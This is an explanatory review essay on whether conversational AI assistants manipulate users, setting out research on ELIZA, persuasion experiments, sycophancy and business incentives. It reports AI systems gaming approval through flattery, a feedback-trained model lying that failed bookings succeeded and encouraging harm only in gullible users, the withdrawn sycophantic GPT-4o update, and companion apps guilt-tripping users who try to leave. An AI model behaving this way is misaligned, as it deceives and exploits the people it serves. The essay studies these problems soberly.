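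### Relationships that change what users want

Few people feel that they have a close relationship with their phone or with a recommendation algorithm, even though people in Britain spend almost five hours a day on their phones and the algorithms hold a great deal of information about their tastes. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) uses research on how people treat computers to explain why. For people to feel such a relationship with a technology, it has to give social cues, such as greetings and jokes. It also has to seem like a source of communication, as a chatbot does, rather than a channel for it, like a phone delivering a friend's message.

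People can respond to a chatbot as if it were a person even when they know it is a program. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chatbot that followed simple rules to imitate a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew that it was a program, but after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room.

Something similar happened about sixty years ago, which counts against the claim that chatbots have created a new mechanism. Kirk and colleagues think the important change is from single interactions to lasting relationships. In close relationships, each person's behaviour affects the other, neither is easy to replace, and what happened earlier affects what happens next. An assistant that remembers past conversations, adapts to one user and takes over more of that user's tasks can lead the user to perceive such a relationship, whether or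 not the assistant feels anything.

Such a relationship makes it harder to align the assistant, meaning to make it do what people want. Developers usually specify or demonstrate a goal, check whether the system meets it, and correct the system if it doesn't. This works best if the user's goals are stable and independent of the system. But suppose someone asks an assistant for help with making friends. After six months of pleasant evening chats with it, the user no longer wants to go out and gives the assistant top ratings. The assistant now meets the user's goals partly because it has changed them.

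Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment" for aligning AI with human goals while accounting for how people and AI influence each other. Developers would have to consider whether an assistant should satisfy a user's immediate wishes or sometimes challenge them for the user's long-term benefit. They would also have to ask which of the user's new preferences are really their own, and whether the assistant is replacing human company.

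In "social reward hacking", an AI assistant uses social cues to shape a user's preferences or perceptions in ways that earn short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Excessive flattery is one example. The term builds on ordinary reward hacking, in which an AI system earns its reward in a way its designers did not want, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. Scammers also use social cues, building trust to get money or information. Kirk and colleagues worry most about social reward hacking that neither the system nor the user intends, because people can at least recognise and guard against a scammer.

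They acknowledge that recommendation systems already influence preferences, but claim that emotional attachment could make this influence stronger. Their argument supports the view that assistants combine influence and attachment in a new way. To test the claim, researchers could follow people for months, giving some an assistant that remembers them and behaves like a friend, and others an equally capable but impersonal one. If both groups' preferences changed in the same way, the relationship would not be adding to the influence. Most existing studies last a single session, which is too short to settle the question.

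### A persuader unlike a person

Peter, Riemer and West (2025) argue in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* that recent language models often write more persuasively and empathetically than people, and excel at inferring a user's traits from text. They write this way without any real empathy. If the paper is right, telling users not to anthropomorphise the models will become less and less effective.

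Riemer goes further in the University of Sydney's *With AI, instead of super intelligence, we've created super communicators* (2025), saying that people no longer merely ascribe human traits to machines, because the machines are now anthropomorphic by nature. This blurs the distinction between human-likeness and anthropomorphism. The claim is more plausible if it means that the human-like cues are now too strong for most people to ignore.

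The journal abstract describes the article as a perspective, which is an overview that argues for a position. A popular version, *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* (Peter, West and Riemer, 2025), calls it a "comprehensive meta-analysis", which suggests a firmer result than a perspective can provide.

The article warns of deception and manipulation when users cannot tell an AI system from a person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* reports that people cannot reliably tell the two apart in short conversations. A clear label would remove much of this danger if users noticed and believed it. It would do less to reduce the danger Kirk and colleagues describe, since Weizenbaum's secretary already knew ELIZA was a program.

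Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, compare AI systems with human persuaders. An AI system can draft many replies and send the one it predicts will be most persuasive, as a politician might choose among speeches by a team of writers. It does not get tired or worry about its reputation. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may not see that patient for months, but an AI system could send reminders as often as works best and adjust them using what it has learned from other patients. A virtual partner could answer "What should I get for dinner?" by naming a restaurant that had paid for the mention, while a celebrity cannot record a separate advertisement for every fan.

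People who make this case think AI can persuade without intent. In 2022, Google asked its engineer Blake Lemoine to check whether LaMDA, a conversational language model, used discriminatory language. After talking to it at length, he became convinced that it was sentient. Google had not designed LaMDA to convince him of this, and his supervisor dismissed the claim.

AI systems also have disadvantages as persuaders. They have no body language, and they can't recommend a restaurant from experience. Some people distrust new technology or the companies that control it. People often conform to the views of those around them, but Burtell and Woodside say it is unclear whether this carries over to a private chat with a machine. They also list the lack of human speech patterns as a weakness, but this no longer applies to assistants with realistic voices.

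Burtell and Woodside compare AI systems with human persuaders mainly to argue that AI is a new kind of influencer. This argument would be wrong if the differences didn't affect what people believe or do, for example if people stopped listening to a tireless persuader as soon as they would to a tired one. Burtell and Woodside cite figures from the makers of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot designed to prolong conversations. Its sessions averaged 23 turns, compared with nine for text conversations between people. This suggests that people will talk to such a system for longer, but a long conversation doesn't necessarily change a person's opinions.

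## The case that these are old vulnerabilities on a larger scale

Flattery, guilt trips and misplaced trust are much older than chatbots. Sceptics argue that assistants exploit the same weaknesses as salespeople and advertisers, and that the main change is how many people someone can reach and how cheaply. They deny that conversation with a machine brings a new mechanism of influence. They also cite evidence that people resist persuasion better than most warnings about AI assume, so persuasion may achieve little even when it is very cheap.

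### Social responses to simple programs

Weizenbaum built ELIZA, his imitation psychotherapist, between 1964 and 1966. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, it was the first program designed explicitly to interact with people.

The program Weizenbaum (1966) described in *ELIZA* did very little. It searched each typed sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, split the sentence around it using a template, and fitted the pieces into a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", it recognised only "you" and "me". It dropped the opening words, swapped the pronouns and printed "What makes you think I hate you". It would have treated any other verb the same way as "hate". If a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum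 had tried held about 50 keywords.

The role of therapist hid these limits. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, so they supplied the insight themselves. Weizenbaum reported that some were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He saw a danger in this, because people who think a program understands them may also trust its judgement.

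He did not say how many users reacted this way. Experiments with ordinary computers provide firmer evidence. *Computers are social actors* (Nass, Steuer and Tauber, 1994) helped start research on the social rules that people apply to computers. One of these rules is politeness. People tend to judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks for their opinion.

Nass and colleagues tested this in two studies of 30 people each. In one, participants did a task with a computer that communicated only in text, then evaluated its performance by answering questions on the same computer, on another identical computer, or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave it better ratings, and their ratings varied less. The pattern was the same in the other study, where the computers used a voice.

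Plain text was therefore enough to produce a social response, without a face, a voice or any talk of feelings. Participants were not as polite when a different but identical computer asked the questions, which suggests they were responding to the particular computer in front of them. In a 1992 talk, Nass reported that even people who knew computers well applied rules such as trusting praise of others more than self-praise, so lack of experience does not explain the effect. People in experiments of this kind have firmly denied responding socially.

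These results support the claim that the tendency is old and needs few cues. But a kinder rating is a small courtesy, and it does not show that text on a screen changed what anyone believed or bought. ELIZA's illusion also had limits. Weizenbaum observed that a speaker will make excuses for a partner's odd replies, but that the speaker's whole image of the partner may collapse if the excuses become too elaborate. Modern assistants rarely require such excuses, so an illusion that was brief with ELIZA may now last for months.

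### Resistance to persuasion

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are not gullible. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) summarises his account of "open vigilance", the checks people make on what others tell them. People compare a message with what they already believe, consider whether good arguments support it, and ask whether the source is reliable and well-intentioned. The same checks also lead people to accept good information, such as surprising facts about physics from scientists they trust.

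Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis that pooled earlier studies covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. It found that people are good at spotting false news and are more likely to doubt true stories than to believe false ones. Wariness of the source may also protect people from being misled by assistants for now. In a survey that Simon and Altay cite, only 27 percent of people trusted generative AI for news and information about politics.

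These checks apply to what people are told, so they protect less against omissions. The insurance assistant that left out the flood exclusion would pass all of them, because its statements were true, its reasons were relevant and the buyer had no sign of the commission.

Election campaigns provide some of the best measurements of how hard persuasion is. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 40 existing field experiments and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect of mail, phone calls and canvassing on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Their best guess for online and television advertising was also zero, but they had less evidence for it. The experiments chose at random which individual voters to contact, and opponents did not know who was in which group, so the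 common objection that rival campaigns cancel each other out does not apply.

The nine new experiments are the most relevant to assistants because they tested doorstep conversations. Nearly all of them also found no effect on which candidate people supported on election day, so two-way conversation does not guarantee persuasion.

Kalla and Broockman attribute the result to the fact that in a general election most voters go by party label, and by election day voters have already heard the arguments they care about. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow. They also persuaded people many months before general elections, but the effect faded.

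Some campaigns found persuadable voters by running experiments early in the race. In one state, this method gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing whom to visit based on polls, experience and intuition, according to a summary from the Scholars Strategy Network (2017).

Many questions people ask an assistant look more like these exceptions. Someone who asks which insurance to buy, or whether a pain needs a doctor, has no party label to follow and may hear no opposing case. Kalla and Broockman's findings are strong evidence that a persuasive message cannot easily swing a presidential election, but weak evidence about shopping or health. Advertising research is closer to these everyday choices. A meta-analysis cited by Simon and Altay found that spending one percent more on advertising typically raised sales by only about a tenth of a percent. But advertisements cannot answer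 a customer's objections, as an assistant can.

### Fears about AI-generated misinformation

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, applied similar reasoning to the fear that generative AI would produce more, better and more personalised misinformation. They argued that more false stories would make little difference, because they are already free and plentiful. Most internet users see very few of them, while a small group with low trust in institutions or strong political loyalties seeks them out.

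Better fakes would also matter less than people feared, because Photoshop had long made convincing fakes possible and most people get their news from mainstream outlets. AI can improve reliable news too. To tip the balance towards misinformation, it would have to increase misinformation's appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content. AI makes it cheaper to write a message personalised for one person, but not to deliver it to them.

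Simon and Altay compared the predictions with what happened in the 2024 elections. In India, a study of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages found fewer than two dozen with AI-generated content. Meta reported that AI produced less than one percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during that year's elections. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on elections, but not subtler ones.

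Most of this concerns posts, images and recordings that many people can see. Counts of viral messages do not measure what an assistant told someone in private. Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility of chatbots forming relationships with people and then feeding them misinformation, calling it "entirely speculative". The 2025 paper does discuss one-to-one dialogue in its sections on chatbots as a source of election information and on relationships with AI. Its section on personalisation covers both advertisements and chatbots.

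Simon and Altay argue that a chatbot's mistakes about elections are not very different from those of friends and relatives, whom people listen to without greatly changing their politics. On relationships, they point out that partners often share political views, but mostly because people choose partners who already agree with them. There is little evidence that partners persuade each other to change positions. If a spouse can't change someone's politics, an AI companion seems unlikely to do much better.

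This is a good reason to doubt that companions will transform elections. It is less reassuring about other decisions, because partners plainly influence where people live, how they spend money and whom they see. Simon and Altay also accept that conversations with language models have changed opinions on subjects such as vaccines and conspiracy theories. They caution that researchers paid the participants, and that people might not engage the same way outside an experiment.

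### Salespeople, advertisements and feeds

If assistants only enlarge old vulnerabilities, they should resemble older persuaders in the ways that affect their influence. The table compares the two on five points. Reciprocity here means that each side responds to the other and has something to gain or lose.

| | Assistant | Salesperson | Targeted advertisement | Social media feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
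| Reciprocity | Answers every remark, but has nothing of its own to lose | Answers every remark, and can lose a sale or a customer's goodwill | None | Changes what it shows in response to clicks |
| Memory | Can retain what a user said in earlier conversations | Remembers some regular customers | Draws on stored data about the person | Draws on a long record of clicks and viewing |
| Cost per person | Low for the company that runs it | High | Low to produce, but the advertiser pays to reach people | Very low for the platform |
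| Knowledge of the target | The user's own account of plans and worries, plus inferences | Whatever the customer says or shows | Inferences from data that may be old or wrong | Inferences from behaviour |
| Accountability | An identifiable company, but private conversations | A named person and usually an employer | An identifiable buyer and, for some advertisements, a public archive | An identifiable company, but a different feed for each user |

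An AI assistant is most like a salesperson in that it can answer objections. Burtell and Woodside count an assistant's tirelessness as an advantage over human persuaders, but in 2025 Simon and Altay found no good evidence that tirelessness makes an assistant more persuasive.

Assistants now come closer to feeds in what they remember and know about their users, and may have surpassed them. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that language models held no direct information about their users, which severely limited personalisation. By 2025, Simon and Altay noted that ChatGPT and Gemini could remember users' preferences, and that models could guess people's locations and occupations from ordinary Reddit posts. They still doubted that this would help political persuaders much, because information goes out of date and AI companies are unlikely to share it with outsiders. The second reason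 doesn't apply to the AI companies themselves, which already hold the information.

The argument about cost has the same limit. A political party that wants to persuade people through a chatbot has to get them to use it, and Simon and Altay cite research finding that traditional campaign methods are currently easier to scale. The company behind a popular assistant has users who open the app themselves, so the comparison with advertising fails in its case. Simon and Altay accept that a company might manipulate its own users, but they expect regulation and a public backlash to restrain it.

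A backlash depends on somebody noticing. After the 2024 American election, researchers could search Meta's and Google's public advertising archives for deceptive uses of AI, but they could not search people's private chats. However, a conversation with an assistant may leave a complete transcript, while a sales pitch in a shop usually leaves no record. A regulator with the power to demand transcripts could hold the assistant's company to account more easily than the shop.

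### Whether scale is enough to make a difference

Even if the psychology is old, a large change in cost and reach can matter as much as a new mechanism. Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* makes a similar point about elections. It accepts that many fears are overblown but argues that AI may change the media landscape enough to cause real harm.

Suppose a misleading sales pitch leads one customer in a thousand to make a bad purchase. A salesperson who talks to 20 customers a day will cause one such purchase about once every ten working weeks. An assistant that gives the same pitch to 50 million people will cause 50,000 of them, although it is no more persuasive than the salesperson.

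Lower costs could also make rare methods routine. Kalla and Broockman found that only campaigns with considerable resources and sophistication could run the experiments needed to identify persuadable voters. A company with millions of users could continuously test different replies on them, see who responded to what, and adjust, without needing to discover any new human weakness.

A message that has no effect on anyone's vote won't change an election, even if it reaches a hundred million people. Scale is therefore more worrying for purchases and personal decisions, where small effects are more plausible, than for the final weeks of a general election.

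A sceptic can accept all this and still reject new legal categories. If assistants only make old wrongs easier to commit, governments could apply existing consumer protection law against misleading claims and hidden advertising, and pay for more enforcement. Concealing a commission is the same wrong in a chat as in a shop, so an offence of AI manipulation might punish people for using the technology rather than for their conduct.

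Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, shares some of this scepticism. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose warns against moral panic and favours disclosure of paid content and safeguards aimed at documented harms. But Ambrose calls chatbots and social media "vastly different" and, while opposing broad new restrictions, supports some new rules, including a device setting that signals to apps when a user is a child.

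Consumer protection fits the case of the insurance assistant well, because it involves a seller, a purchase and a misleading omission. It is harder to apply to the user who wanted help making friends and ended up staying in with the assistant, because that user may have bought nothing and been told nothing false.

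## The case that training and business incentives are the main source of risk

The user who ended up staying in with the assistant rewarded the company with nightly visits and top ratings. Some researchers think that rewards like these are the main source of danger. On this view, it matters less whether an assistant chats, speaks or has a name than what the company trains it to achieve and how the company makes money. For example, an insurance assistant that leaves out the flood exclusion can have the same voice and chat window as an honest one.

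### How training on approval can reward manipulation

Language models often show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Training on users' approval can strengthen it without anyone asking for it.

Suppose many users tell an assistant about quarrels at work. Some of its replies point out what the user did wrong, and others take the user's side. Users rate the replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the developer trains the model to give more replies like the approved ones, and the process repeats with more users. If taking the user's side gets more approval, the model does it a little more often after each round.

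The developer only wanted replies that people like, and the users only rated what they read. But a rating reflects whether a reply was true or did the user any good only where the user could tell. Users also rate a reply long before they discover any harm from following it. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, therefore calls sycophancy predictable. If people reward affirmation, a model learns to treat comforting someone and endorsing their view as the same thing.

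Manipulation can win more approval than honesty, even if most users dislike it, when an assistant uses it only on the users who respond well to it. In a hypothetical example, an honest reply wins approval 80 percent of the time from all users, while flattery wins approval 95 percent of the time from 5 percent of users and 60 percent of the time from the rest.

| Behaviour | Approval from the 5% | Approval from the 95% | Overall approval |
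|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Flatters everyone | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.6175 |
| Flatters only the 5% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.8075 |

Flattering everyone scores 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.6175, much worse than honesty. Flattering only the susceptible users scores 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.8075, slightly better than honesty. Training for approval therefore favours a model that is honest with most people and flatters the few who reward it.

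A developer who looked only at the average would see approval rise by three quarters of a percentage point and might conclude that the model had improved. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would expect to find flattery in about five, even though the susceptible users would get it every time.

The model has to identify these users, but not with certainty. If *p* is the probability that a particular user is susceptible, flattery has the higher expected approval when 0.95*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*) is greater than 0.80, which means *p* is above about 57 percent. A few remarks about being lonely or needing reassurance might be enough to raise *p* above that threshold, so conversation matters on this view too.

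Feedback from paid raters is less risky in this respect. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. If the raters in the example were a cross-section of users whom the model could not tell apart, training would favor honest replies.

### Experiments with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training produces this kind of targeting. The researchers took a small language model from Meta that already had safety training and retrained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

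The experiments used four settings. In the first, users talked to the assistant as if to a therapist and approved when it supported a harmful desire. The assistant learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. In the second, it tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and users tended to disapprove if it mentioned the error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip. In the third, users were unsure about trying something harmful, and the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, users talked about politics. The assistant was already agreeable in these conversations, and it came to endorse even extreme opinions.

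In these tests, harmful behaviour could win positive feedback from every simulated user. The researchers then repeated the therapy test with only 2 percent of users like this. The model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2 percent and behaved properly with almost everyone else. The users' background notes hinted at whether they were gullible or independent, which made the model's task easier than it would be with real people. However, Williams and colleagues report that the result did not depend on telling the model that these users were gullible.

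Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the therapy model's scores on standard safety tests but made little difference to its behaviour, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. The researchers also had a second AI model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

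Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes described deceiving users for their own benefit. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model arrived at its answer, so this apparent evidence of intent may be misleading.

The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in commercial products, because the users were simulated and the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what those users approved of. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues that used human raters. It found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead people about whether the models' answers to factual and coding questions are correct.

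*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) extends the argument from approval to commercial competition. In its experiments, language models competed for simulated audiences, for example to make sales or attract attention on social media. Training improved performance slightly, while deception and disinformation rose sharply. These audiences were also simulated, but a reward based on sales is closer than a thumbs-up to what many companies want from an assistant.

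### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally demonstrated the risk with real users when it updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

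OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

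The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy. The company went by the users' reaction and launched the model, which it later described as the wrong decision.

This is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer, because the people in the trial liked the version that OpenAI had to withdraw. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs ratings caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. It did not report retraining the model without the ratings to see whether the sycophancy disappeared.

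*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, argues that using thumbs ratings or user trials as feedback will always push models towards sycophancy. OpenAI's account supports the more limited claim that the push depends on how much weight the other signals have. The sycophancy was widespread enough that people noticed and complained within days. If the model had flattered only a small group who enjoyed it, there might have been few complaints.

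### How sycophantic advice affects people

A sycophantic assistant would do little harm if people ignored the flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined both how common sycophancy is and how it affects the people who receive it. Their study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, appeared in *Science*.

The researchers tested 11 models and found that, on average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and the models still sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. The Decoder describes one case where someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without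 bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered that the writer had not been in the wrong and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

Three experiments with 2,405 people measured the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. Compared with those who chatted with the disapproving model, those who chatted with the sycophantic one rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts.

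In the live chat, participants also rated the sycophantic advice as better, trusted the model more, and were 13 percent more willing to use it again for similar questions. A company that trains on ratings or return visits could therefore reinforce the behaviour that made people less willing to apologise.

One of the experiments with imagined conflicts also varied whether the replies were warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. In another experiment, whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply made no significant difference to these judgements either. These results support the incentives view because participants' judgements depended on what the reply said rather than how human it seemed.

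Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so their results show the difference between approval and disapproval. Some of that difference may exist because criticism made people more willing to apologise. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct. The study also measured only whether people said they would return, not whether they did.

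### What companion apps say when users leave

A company can also benefit from keeping people in a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, examines what happens when users of companion apps say goodbye. In records from three chatbots, between 11.5 and 23.2 percent of conversations included a farewell, a clear sign that the user is about to leave.

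The researchers audited six popular apps by running 200 short conversations on each, with GPT-4o writing the user's side, and ending each conversation with a standard farewell. Two of the researchers then checked whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative. They counted a reply as manipulative if it made the user feel guilty, suggested it was too soon to leave, hinted at something the user would miss, pressed for a response, ignored the farewell, or described physically holding the user back.

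| App | Manipulative answers to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five was 37.4 percent. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and unlike the others it sold no premium extras. This fits the incentives view, but one app is weak evidence, and the rates for the other five do not closely match their business models. Chai carried advertisements, which earn more the longer people stay, but it had a lower rate than Replika, which carried none. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the messages came from training, developers' instructions or something else.

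To test whether such messages work, they had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages. After the polite goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five manipulative messages kept people longer than the polite goodbye did. The least effective was a plea that the companion existed only for the user and needed them, which kept people for 42 seconds.

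The hint about one more thing kept people in the conversation by making them curious, while several of the other messages made people angry enough to write back. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, people repeated that they wanted to leave. Training a system to maximise the number of messages would reward it for getting these replies.

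The experiment is probably better evidence about short delays than about control over people's lives. Participants said goodbye because they were instructed to, so many had no pressing reason to leave, and even the most effective message kept them for less than two minutes.

### Users who resent it or leave

A business that annoys its customers may lose them. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a farewell exchange from a fictional companion app and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, whether they would consider giving the app up. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the needy plea and 74 after a message in which the companion grabbed the user's arm. People who saw either of the last two messages were also more inclined to warn others about the app and to think the company deserved to be sued.

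*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions among ChatGPT users, found that some people who noticed sycophancy began using the chatbot only for practical tasks. Many believed that the company had made it sycophantic on purpose to keep them engaged. Their belief shows that flattery can make users trust a company less, though it does not prove the company's motive.

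Companies have some reason to restrain themselves, because companion apps lose many users over time and a subscription is worth more if the customer renews it. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

This protects users only from manipulation that they notice and dislike. The hint about one more thing kept people in the chat longest, but it did not make them significantly more inclined to quit the app. The online discussions come from people who had spotted the flattery, so they are weak evidence about people who had not. One user wrote that lonely people begin to accept the flattery. Long-term satisfaction is an imperfect target too, since the user who stopped wanting to go out was satisfied for months.

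### Three questions that divide the views

Supporters of all three views can accept most of this evidence. Those who think assistants only enlarge old vulnerabilities can point out that commission has always tempted salespeople to mislead. If someone thinks conversation creates new vulnerabilities, they can reply that advertisers could never have used a billboard to identify the 2 percent of users who were easy to exploit. The views differ more clearly in their predictions on three questions.

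| Question | Conversation creates new vulnerabilities | Assistants enlarge old vulnerabilities | Training and incentives are the main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does dialogue add persuasive force? | Yes, a chat persuades more than the same content on a page | Little, beyond what a salesperson gains by answering objections | Less than a change in what the assistant is trying to achieve |
| Does human-likeness add influence? | Yes, users confide more and follow the same advice more often | Little, because plain text already prompts social responses | Little, unless training rewards the assistant for exploiting closeness |
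| Does repeated use build dependence? | Yes, as the relationship deepens | No more than with older media, and many users grow wary or bored | Mainly where the company gains from time spent or return visits |

To measure the effect of dialogue itself, researchers have to vary the assistant's goal separately from the format. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of a sales pitch for the effect of a chat. The shopping experiment described earlier favours the incentives view, because promotion by the chatbot mattered far more than moving products into a chat. But the experiment concerned purchases, and dialogue might matter more for beliefs that people are ready to defend.

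The results on tone from Cheng and colleagues count against the idea that human-like warmth makes advice more influential. But their participants read a single reply from a source they didn't know, while the argument that human-likeness creates new vulnerabilities is about trust that builds up over time.

The evidence on dependence is the thinnest. De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint about one more thing worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. It therefore did not need a relationship to work, but neither period is long enough for one to form. In an episode of Harvard Thinking's *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, De Freitas says that talking to a caring chatbot made people less lonely each day for a week, but they did not start the next day any less lonely. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, takes this as a sign of addictive technology. The same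 pattern could appear with a daily phone call to a friend, which few people would call addictive. To tell whether the relationship or the business model builds dependence, researchers would have to assign people to similar companions for months, some trained to bring users back and others trained to help them manage without one.

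## Whether conversation changes minds more than other media

If conversation itself makes people easier to influence, an AI model should change more minds in a chat than with a written message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*.

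Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers compared these second ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. The chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

### Chat against a written message

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting. GPT-4o shifted opinions 2.9 points (41 percent) more in a chat than with its written message, and GPT-4.5 shifted them 3.6 points (52 percent) more. The written messages therefore achieved about two thirds of the chats' effect. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of GPT-4o's chats remained.

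This counts against the view that dialogue adds little. But it does not show that the back-and-forth caused the difference, because a nine-minute chat probably contained more arguments than a 200-word message. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking some participants to read transcripts of other people's chats.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found, by contrast, that interactive messages in the United States were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this work as smaller in scale, and a small experiment can easily miss an advantage of three points. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments with 4,829 people that reading AI-written messages, without a conversation, changed attitudes even on polarised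 subjects such as a ban on assault weapons.

### What made some models more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a model trained with ten times as much computing power shifted opinions 1.6 points further on average. Post-training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believed to be the same size differed by 3.5 points in how far they shifted opinions.

The researchers then trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This made versions of Llama, Meta's freely available model, 2.3 points more persuasive. The smallest version went from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o, although the reward model that chose its replies was a version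 of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Training Llama to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference.

Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling a model to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, was less effective than just telling it to be persuasive.

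Factual claims seem to explain much of this pattern. In comparisons of the different instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all the conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the explainable differences in persuasiveness.

The claims were mostly true. The researchers had an AI model with web search check 466,769 of them, and it rated 81 percent as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. However, accuracy usually fell as persuasiveness rose:

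| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts | Higher | Accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% |
| Choosing Llama's replies with the reward model | Up 2.3 points | Accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points |
| Moving from the older GPT-4o to the newer one | Up 3.5 points | Accurate claims fell by 12.5 percentage points |

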